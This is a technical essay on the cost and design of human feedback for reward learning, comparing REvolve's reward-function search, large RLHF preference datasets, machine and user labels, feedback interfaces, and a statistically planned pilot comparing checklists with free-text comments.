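Computing costs about ten times as much as the evaluators, even if they watch in the slowest way. The GPU price is old and belongs to a much weaker chip than the A100s in REvolve, but computing would remain the larger expense at any price above 10 cents per GPU-hour. At the price used here, the evaluators would have to earn $153 an hour to cost as much as the GPUs.

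In the Atari run, by contrast, labour cost more than computing. Christiano and colleagues spent about $25 on computing and $36 on five hours of labour at the federal minimum wage. They trained one policy per run, whereas REvolve trains 112.

A team that uses REvolve can therefore save little money on evaluators. If evaluators spent a minute per pair choosing and writing a comment, instead of 20 seconds choosing and ticking boxes, labour would rise by about $240, or 4% of the total cost. Stopping after the fifth generation, when progress had levelled off, would save 1,600 GPU-hours, which cost more than all the human judgements combined.

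These sums leave out Hazra and colleagues' second run of the search with a different random seed, which doubles the computing, and the new group of evaluators who made the final ranking. The sums also leave out the engineers' time. Forty hours of it at $75 an hour would cost $3,000, several times the evaluators' pay.

### Why language models need so many more

RLHF's reputation for needing huge amounts of data comes from language models. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT used human rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Meta collected over a million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. The InternLM2-Reward models used 2.4 million pairs, mainly in English and Chinese.

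*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection here, with 40 million pairs of answers gathered from public datasets, and uses 26 million of them to train a series of reward models. People checked or labelled pairs only in the first of two stages, which covered about a million pairs. That stage also included many machine labels, so a million is an upper limit on the human judgements. Language models and reward models handled the remaining 39 million pairs without further human supervision.

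These reward models have to score a much wider range of outputs than REvolve's reward code. A driving reward function only scores one car in one kind of simulation, using a handful of variables, while a general reward model has to rank pairs of poems, proofs and replies to a worried patient. One benchmark that Liu, Zeng and colleagues used covers 49 kinds of real-world task. If each kind needed as many comparisons as REvolve's driving task, the total would be 68,600, and most writing tasks vary more than driving in one simulated neighbourhood.

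REvolve also needs less information from its evaluators, because GPT-4 writes reward terms for qualities of good driving, such as smooth steering and lane keeping, before anyone has watched a clip. The evaluators then choose among 112 finished functions and suggest edits. Picking one of the 112 takes only 6.8 bits of information.

GPT-4 is useful partly because of human feedback that OpenAI had already paid for when it trained its models with RLHF. REvolve's 1,400 comparisons are therefore the additional feedback needed for a new task. Comparing them with all the preference data used to train a language model leaves the earlier feedback out of REvolve's total.

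### Minutes and money per comparison

The effort a comparison takes depends mostly on how long it takes to understand the two items. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues asked 18 software developers to choose the better of two pieces of code. Three developers judged each pair, taking 7.8 minutes each on average, or 23.4 person-minutes per pair. Pairs that differed in correctness took 6.8 minutes per developer, while those that differed in speed or security took about 9.

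| Comparison | Human time | Cost at $15.64 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two short robot or game clips | 3 to 5 seconds | 1 to 2 cents |
| Two 35-second driving clips, with ticks | 90 seconds (assumed) | 39 cents |
| Two pieces of code, one developer | 7.8 minutes | $2.03 |
| Two pieces of code, three developers | 23.4 minutes | $6.10 |

At the code study's pace, a million comparisons would take 390,000 hours, or nearly 200 working years. The minimum wage is also probably too low an estimate for the study's developers, almost all of whom had more than two years of experience. The three judgements for each comparison would cost $23.40 at $60 an hour, and $39 at $100 an hour, a plausible rate for a specialist. Rubrics take even more time. The 28 hours that went into one question in ResearchRubrics would cover about 70 code comparisons with three developers each.

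Disagreement raises the price of each usable comparison. For one part of the study, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues started from 309 programming tasks and kept only the 145 pairs on which the three developers did not conflict. If all 309 pairs took the average time, each pair they kept took 50 person-minutes of work, or about $13.

More time did not always produce a right answer. On security, the developers' majority verdict scored only 59.7%, because they marked 73.9% of the pairs as equally secure and each tie counted as half a point. When the majority did choose, it was right about 87% of the time. The developers mostly couldn't see a difference, and three more generalists probably wouldn't have seen one either. A security specialist might charge several times as much per hour and still provide usable labels for less money.

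### When a general reward model pays for itself

A team with many tasks can edit a reward function for each of them or invest in one reward model that covers them all. The second option has a large fixed cost $F$ and a smaller cost for each new task. If $c_{\text{edit}}$ is the cost of a new task with edited reward functions and $c_{\text{model}}$ the cost with the general reward model, the two options cost the same after

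$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_{\text{edit}}-c_{\text{model}}}$$

tasks. The following example is for a company that wants many driving behaviours, from cautious parking to motorway merging. It assumes that:

- evaluators cost $16 an hour and take 90 seconds per comparison, and a GPU-hour costs $1;
- an edited reward function takes 1,400 comparisons and 112 trained policies per task, at 50 GPU-hours per policy;
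- the general reward model takes 50,000 comparisons and 1,000 GPU-hours once, then 200 comparisons and three trained policies for each new task;
- engineers spend equally long on both.

An edited reward function then costs $6,160 per task, of which $560 is labour and $5,600 is computing. The general reward model costs $21,000 to set up and $230 per task. It saves $5,930 per task, so it breaks even after about 3.5 tasks and is cheaper overall from the fourth.

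If only comparisons counted, the general model would not break even until the 42nd task, because it needs 50,000 comparisons at the start and saves 1,200 per task. Most of the money it saves comes from training three policies per task instead of 112.

The break-even point therefore depends heavily on the simulator. If training a policy took half a GPU-hour instead of 50, the search would be cheap and the general model much harder to justify:

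| Assumptions | Slow simulator | Fast simulator |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 tasks | 40 tasks |
| 1,000 new comparisons per task for the general model | 4 tasks | 98 tasks |
| Evaluators cost $100 an hour | 15 tasks | 42 tasks |

The figure of 50,000 comparisons is the least certain. If it were 500,000, the break-even point in the slow simulator would move from the fourth task to the 34th. A general reward model may also misjudge a kind of driving missing from its training data, and 200 comparisons will then be enough to reveal the problem but not to fix it.

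On paper, the cheapest way to handle a single task is to train a reward model for that task alone, as in the Atari games. The 5,500 comparisons of ten-second clips would cost $368, and training three policies would add $150. The total of about $520 is less than a tenth of the cost of the REvolve search. With 20 training runs, it would still be below $1,400. Nobody has shown that 5,500 comparisons are enough for this car, which has to drive from camera images, but the $520 could rise tenfold and still be less than the search cost. The estimate also doesn't account for the value of readable code.

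### Machine labels and the checking they need

A language model can make the comparisons for a small fraction of the price. In figures from Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model cost about 6 cents per pair, and a 12-billion-parameter model they had trained to judge code cost about a hundredth of a cent or less.

| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Cost per pair |
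|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% | $6.10 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 68.9% | 78.3% | 99.0% | 6 cents |
| Trained model, 12 billion parameters | 58.0% | 76.1% | 96.6% | 0.005 cents |

Averaged over the three columns, both models scored higher than the developers, but the small model's correctness score was close to the 50% expected from random guessing. A team that trained on the small model's labels would save nearly all of the labeling cost, but its own model would learn very little about which code works.

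The security result somewhat overstates the models' ability, because the test pairs covered the kind of flaw that software already detects. An automatic analyser had found every flaw, and GPT-4o had written the repairs. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably judge correctness better. A team still has to measure accuracy for each category of its own material, since an overall figure won't reveal a weak category.

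Machine judges also respond to things that shouldn't matter. When Liu, Nguyen and colleagues left the comments in the code, one of their trained models fell from 63.0% to 59.1% on correctness and another from 59.5% to 53.3%. They suspect that reassuring comments make faulty code look better. Human checkers should therefore look for patterns in the errors as well as count them.

Checking a fixed number of pairs in each category is cheaper than checking a fixed share of the data. If a judge is right about 80% of the time, checking about 680 pairs is enough to measure its accuracy to within three percentage points, whether it has labelled ten thousand pairs or ten million. At $6.10 each, that costs about $4,150 per category. The check needs a more reliable standard than the judge, so a vote by generalists is not suitable for security. Where tests can determine the answer, running the code is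 better than asking people or a model.

### Using human labels to guide machine labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues used people for more than a final check. Their first stage ran through eight rounds of the following loop:

1. People label a set of pairs under a strict protocol.
2. A reward model trained on machine-labelled pairs tries to predict the human labels.
3. A program looks for unlabelled pairs that resemble the ones the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
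4. Language models label these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.
5. The reward model trains again on the enlarged set.

For each human-labelled pair, the program retrieves up to eight similar ones. It retrieves all eight if the reward model's prediction was wrong, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, if the model gave the right answer a probability $p$ of more than one half. A correct prediction therefore leads to one new pair at $p = 0.9$ and four at $p = 0.55$. As a result, most machine labels go where the reward model is weak, and one human label can guide several machine labels.

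The second stage accepted pairs whose existing labels matched the reward model's predictions and used language models to judge the rest. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another filter. About 5 million pairs passed without new labelling.

In experiments with the first round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points over machine filtering without them.

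The gain also depended on what evaluators had to work with. Evaluators who saw only the conversation and two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a description of what a good answer to that request should contain, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points regardless of how they were judged, so the gain of 0.4 may not be real, but the gain of 3.2 almost certainly is. Paying for ten minutes of judgement from an evaluator with all these resources may therefore be better value than ten quick opinions.

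The same project provides evidence in favour of machine labels. In an early version with 16 million pairs, the largest improvements came in the second stage, which used no human labelling. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement over the starting model. A model trained on only 290,000 filtered pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size. Liu, Zeng and colleagues conclude that their approach relies heavily on human annotation, though they could not afford to run the newest reasoning models as judges. Stronger judges may need fewer human examples.

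### Labels from users

Chatbot users can provide comparisons without being paid. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which one the user prefers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no obligation to choose carefully, and that the company can't insert test questions into their conversations.

Their solution is to take the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$, from 0 to 1, prefers it with probability

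$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.7, so a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a careless user picks it 50% of the time. If the company separates the two groups at 60%, it would misclassify about 2% of each group after 100 choices per user, but about 15% after 25. Many users will never make 100 choices, so much of the free data will come from people whose attentiveness is hard to estimate.

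The method still needs some paid labels to estimate $\mu$, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with $\mu$ at 0.6, or mostly careless with $\mu$ at 1. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples. With 40 labels, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, which is large when the gap between careful and careless users is 20 points. Four hundred labels would reduce the error to just over 2 points.

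Free labels also have a downside for users, who read two answers instead of one and sometimes get the weaker model's work. The filter will treat someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style as careless and remove their opinion.

### Stretching a small set of labels

A company without millions of users can try to make more training data from the labels it has. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, started with 1,000 human comparisons and generated more pairs without writing any new text. Their method uses embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each answer. A small network learns to compress and reconstruct these lists. The method then makes small random changes to the compressed versions of the preferred and rejected answers and turns the results into new training pairs.

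Each new pair keeps the human label of the pair it came from, which is safe only if the original answers differ clearly in quality. Tao and colleagues show mathematically that the guaranteed gap between the new answers shrinks as the random changes and the reconstruction error grow. If the original answers are nearly equal in quality, the label may end up on the worse new answer.

The method produced better reward models than adding pairs written and labelled by language models, and it generated the pairs 18 times faster. Most of that saving is in computing. The method still requires the 1,000 human comparisons, and variations on them can't add preferences missing from the original set. For example, if no pair in that set involves medical advice, the company still has to pay someone to judge pairs that do.

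## Testing the styles against each other with your own evaluators

Few researchers have tried several styles of human input on the same task, and the broadest comparison so far involved no humans. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained reward models on six types of feedback in ten environments, mostly simulated robots and road traffic. A program generated all the feedback from each environment's own reward function:

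- ratings of a clip from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which attach a value to a group of similar moments
- comparisons of two such descriptions

Each type of feedback had 10,000 items. The two types that used descriptions generally led to the best policies, and other types matched or beat clip comparisons, the usual choice in RLHF. Descriptions also remained effective when the program added errors.

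This result is weak evidence about free-text feedback, because a "description" in the experiment contained no words. The program grouped similar moments and gave each group the average of its true rewards, a number almost no one could supply. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions are hard to collect. They also gave every feedback type the same number of items, without adjusting for how much longer some types take to give than others.

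They also found that how closely a learned reward function tracked the true one was a poor guide to how well the trained policy performed. For a simulated humanoid, some policies came close to expert level even though their reward models correlated weakly with the true reward. A fair test of two styles therefore requires training policies and comparing their behaviour.

It is unclear how well simulated results carry over to people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips, and policies trained on their ratings did almost as well as policies trained on simulated ratings. But people often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores, and some used a rating category only once. The study collected only ratings, so it can't show whether several styles would rank the same with real evaluators as with simulated ones.

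### How reliable people are in each style

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) models human error by multiplying the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability number $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 1 leaves the formula unchanged. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a person chooses a clip that is better by 1 point only 52% of the time, instead of 73%. In simulations, comparisons gave more information than demonstrations when people made many errors, and less when people were reliable. Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it, because a computer that overestimates $\beta$ treats mistakes as preferences.

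Seven people also gave comparisons and demonstrations in a small grid world. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by using slippery controls, so the results don't show which style is easier in general. Estimating each person's reliability ($\beta$) from their earlier answers improved learning from the difficult demonstrations but made no difference for the easy comparisons. This supports measuring reliability separately for each style. Ghosal and colleagues left the study of time and mental effort for future work.

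### Changing what evaluators see

Other researchers kept pairwise comparison but changed how the answers are displayed. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for comparing long written answers, in which a language model splits each answer into short claims. The interface fades the claims that are less relevant to the question and links similar claims in the two answers. The result resembles a new checklist for each pair, except that evaluators don't tick anything.

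Each of 160 people recruited online compared five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with an ordinary display. Their choices matched the published preference labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. The gap grew from 4.7 to 6.4 points when Shi and colleagues left out people who were fully certain of their choices. Each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

Whether those 18 seconds are worthwhile depends on how much information each choice gives. An ordinary comparison is right 61.6% of the time, which gives 0.039 bits about which answer is better, while one made with DxHF is right 66.3% of the time and gives 0.078 bits, twice as much. DxHF therefore yields more information per hour if an ordinary comparison takes longer than about 18 seconds, and reading two answers of at least five sentences each almost certainly takes longer than that. This calculation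 assumes the published labels are correct, but they are other people's choices, and the study used only ten conversations.

Shi and colleagues then removed one feature at a time. The 36 people in this test were right 66.7% of the time with the full version, 65.7% without links and about 63% without fading. Each version received 108 judgements, so people gave only one more correct answer with the links than without them. Shi and colleagues consider DxHF unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, because these are properties of the whole text.

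*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for people to judge many situations at once. A program arranges pictures of a simulated robot on a map, with similar ones close together. The evaluator draws loops around groups of similar quality and ranks the groups. Ranking four groups of 20 pictures produces 2,400 comparisons, because there are six pairs of groups and each pair supplies 400.

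Cluster ranking and ordinary comparisons were tested at equal human time. In one task, cluster ranking needed 1,330 seconds to match the best result that ordinary comparisons reached in 3,345, a speed-up of about 2.5 times. In another, it needed 1,800 seconds instead of 12,489, a speed-up of about 7 times. In a third task, both methods soon reached the best possible result.

Most of the data came from simulated evaluators, whose speed the researchers set by timing real people. The simulated comparisons took three seconds each and contained no errors, which favours the older method. But both methods used single pictures, and the goals were poses, such as a robot standing on its head. A single picture can't show jerky steering, so a team working on driving shouldn't expect the same gain.

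### The nearest thing to a checklist against comments

No published study seems to have tested attribute checklists directly against free-text comments and then compared the policies. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, come closest. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a kitchen robot and gave their preferences for its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. They used three methods in varying order:

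| Method | Average time | Amount of input |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with fixed levels | 4 min 10 s | Settings for seven situations |
| Spoken or typed comments | 6 min 16 s | 4 to 226 words |
| Pairwise comparisons | 30 min, the time limit | About 41 of 153 pairs |

Comments took 50% longer than the questionnaire, but participants rated them as less mentally and physically demanding. A team that measured only time would have concluded the questionnaire was easier.

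Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments than for the questionnaire. This order reversed when the researchers left out one of the ten participants, who had done the tiring comparisons just before the comments. The researchers also had participants compare every possible pair, which made comparisons look worse than they need to. The questionnaire had people choose settings, whereas a checklist has them mark faults. The researchers turned only the comments into robot policies, so nobody knows whether the questionnaire would have produced a better robot.

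### A pilot with 40 pairs

A small team can run the missing test on its own task. The following plan assumes driving clips of 35 seconds and a language model that rewrites reward code:

1. Record 40 pairs of clips from policies trained on a few known reward functions. Split them into sets A and B, with 20 pairs of similar difficulty in each.
2. Divide 12 evaluators into four groups of three. Everyone uses the checklist on one set and the comment box on the other. The four groups cover the four combinations of which style comes first and which set goes with it.
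3. Allow 30 minutes for each block, after three practice pairs, with a long break between blocks. In both blocks, evaluators choose the better clip before they tick or comment. Each evaluator sees the pairs in a different random order, because not everybody will finish.
4. Have evaluators fill in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each block.
5. Give the same 40 pairs to four reward engineers, who each have 90 minutes to write a fitness function.
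6. Have the same language model write one reward function from each group's ticks, one from each group's comments and one from each engineer's scores. As a control, it writes one more per group from the choices in the checklist block, without the ticks.
7. Train a policy on each of the 16 reward functions with identical settings.
8. Show the results to new evaluators who don't know which style produced which clip.

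Splitting the pairs into two sets keeps evaluators from judging a clip twice and remembering their first answer. It also shortens the blocks, which matters because 40 pairs of driving clips take 47 minutes just to watch. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), 40 comparisons of vibration signals took about 13 minutes, and participants rated the workload at only 3.7 out of 20.

The control policies test whether ticks help the language model once it knows which clips people preferred, a question Hazra and colleagues left open. All 16 policies together need about 800 GPU-hours, as much computing as one generation of REvolve's driving search. With a faster simulator, a team could train several policies on each reward function and learn more about how much results vary by chance.

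### Why the time should be equal

This plan gives each style six hours of human input. If a pair takes 70 seconds to watch, 20 seconds to judge with a checklist and a minute to judge with a comment, an evaluator can complete 20 checklists in a 30-minute block but only about 14 comments. Requiring 20 of each would take 43 minutes for comments and 30 for checklists, so any advantage for the comments might come from the extra time.

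The imbalance can be much larger for written material. At the pace of the evaluators in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, one person can make about 59 comparisons of summaries or write about 20 comments in an hour.

The exception is when clips come from a real robot and each takes an hour to record. Clips are then scarcer than evaluators' time, so it is fairer to compare the styles using an equal number of clips. In either case, the team should report preparation time separately and list hours by type of worker.

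In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which compared two ways of marking translation errors, evaluators became slightly faster with practice and took breaks that lasted from minutes to hours. The form should therefore stop its clock when the evaluator leaves the page, and the team should compare median times. Other useful things to record are the order of the blocks, replays, ties, unfinished pairs, the exact wording given to the language model, the model's version, and every reward function it wrote.

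### Finding where an error entered

A poor policy may come from a bad judgement, a misread comment, faulty code or unsuccessful training. Several checks can separate these:

| Check | Meaning of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Show a few pairs again in a short extra session | The evaluator is inconsistent |
| Ask evaluators to judge smoothness alone, then compare their answers with the steering log | The evaluator missed a visible fault |
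| Show evaluators the language model's restatement of their feedback | The model misunderstood it |
| Score the 40 pairs with the new reward function and compare the result with people's choices | The code doesn't express the preference |
| Compare the trained policy's total reward with that of the existing clips | If the policy earns less, training failed |

The idea for the smoothness question comes from Ghosal and colleagues, who gave people a known reward to judge by. If evaluators aren't told what to judge by, a comment that doesn't mention jerky steering could mean that the evaluator missed it or didn't mind it. For the fourth check, the team can use the alignment coefficient that Muslimani and colleagues tested with practitioners. To keep the comparison fair, the team should show evaluators the restatements only after the block has ended, and should record the evaluators' corrections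 without using them.

Suppose evaluators report 90% of steering faults correctly and the language model interprets 80% of those reports correctly. Then 72% of the faults reach the reward code in the right form. Perfect reporting would raise this to 80%, while perfect interpretation would raise it to 90%, so the team should work on the model's interpretation first.

Evaluators may also be careful and consistent but mistaken about how the system works. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang had 211 people judge routes past cliff edges, after telling some that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. The instructions changed what people believed about the danger, and those beliefs affected their comparisons, corrections and interventions, with no sign that any of the three was more resistant. Replacing ticks with comments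 probably won't fix this kind of error either. It is better to tell all evaluators the same facts, such as how far the car needs to brake on a wet road, and to check with two questions that they have understood.

### What a 60% win rate can prove

Suppose the new evaluators prefer the policies from comments to those from ticks 60% of the time. That equals an Elo gap of 70 points, similar to the gaps between REvolve's human and automatic versions. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of a win rate $p$ after $n$ comparisons is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the 95% range extends about 1.96 standard errors either way:

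| Comparisons | 95% range for an observed 60% |
|---|---|
| 40 | 45% to 75% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 200 | 53% to 67% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% |

A hundred comparisons appear to be just enough to rule out an even split. But if the true rate is 60%, about half of all pilots will observe less than that, so a team that plans for 100 has only about an even chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs

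$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\times\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2\approx 194.$$

One person's answers tend to resemble each other, which further raises the number of comparisons needed. If each evaluator makes $m$ comparisons and the correlation between answers from the same evaluator is $\rho$, the team has to multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the team needs 378 comparisons, or 19 evaluators.

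Even 378 comparisons measure only the policies in the pilot. To compare the styles themselves, the team has to count how many of the four groups favor comments over ticks. If the styles were equally good, comments would still win in at least three groups 31% of the time, and in all four 6% of the time. The team can make such chance results less likely by adding groups and trained policies, but not by adding evaluators. A pilot of this size can show that a form confuses people or that one style fails badly. When two styles finish close together, the workload scores and the cost are better grounds for choosing.

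### Choosing a style

The choice depends first on whether the team can measure success. If a program can check whether the door is open, a short fitness function is enough, and evaluators only need to look at the winning policies occasionally. If people have to judge the result, a checklist is the natural choice when the team already knows the likely faults, and free-text comments are worth the extra time when it doesn't.

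Lay evaluators can fill in a checklist as well as they can write comments, provided the items describe things they can see. They shouldn't have to set weights. Experts who can't program are most valuable for spotting faults that others can't see, and a team that pays for an hour of a surgeon's time should usually ask for reasons as well as a choice. Reward engineers can write a first formula quickly, but someone else should look for what it leaves out.

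A checklist for one task may not suit the next, so a team with many different tasks will spend a lot of time writing lists. Free-text comments don't need a new form for each task. For a large family of similar tasks, a general reward model may take less effort than either. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that comments work better as instructions over short time horizons and as descriptions over longer ones. For example, "brake earlier here" may be enough for one junction, whereas "passengers dislike sudden stops" can guide the car on other roads.

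When retraining takes minutes, a rough comment followed by a quick look at the result is often the fastest way to find out what people want. If retraining takes two days, a team should put more effort into each round by confirming restatements, asking several evaluators and testing the code on invented situations, all of which take little time compared with a wasted training run.

Mixed designs suit most projects in which people judge the results. A sensible starting form has a comparison, five or six tick boxes, an optional comment and a button for "both are bad". White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an ordinary comparison can't show that both options are bad. They had people rate single clips and report that people found this less demanding and frustrating than comparisons. But averaging more types of feedback doesn't guarantee a better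 policy. When Metz, Geiszl and colleagues averaged reward models for all six of their feedback types, the result matched the best single type for one robot but was no better than average for another.

After a few rounds, the records will often show that the form needs to change:

| Sign | Likely reason | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Optional comments keep naming the same missing fault | The checklist is incomplete | Add the item |
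| Most comments repeat a few complaints | The faults are now known | Move to ticks and keep the comment box |
| Evaluators often reject the restatements | The language model misreads comments | Use ticks, or ask a follow-up question |
| Fitness rises but people's preferences don't | The formula lacks a term | Let evaluators choose between policies |
| Ties increase although easy repeated pairs still get the same answers | The policies have become hard to tell apart | Stop, or test harder situations |
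| Answers get faster and less consistent | Evaluators are tired or bored | Shorten the session before changing the style |
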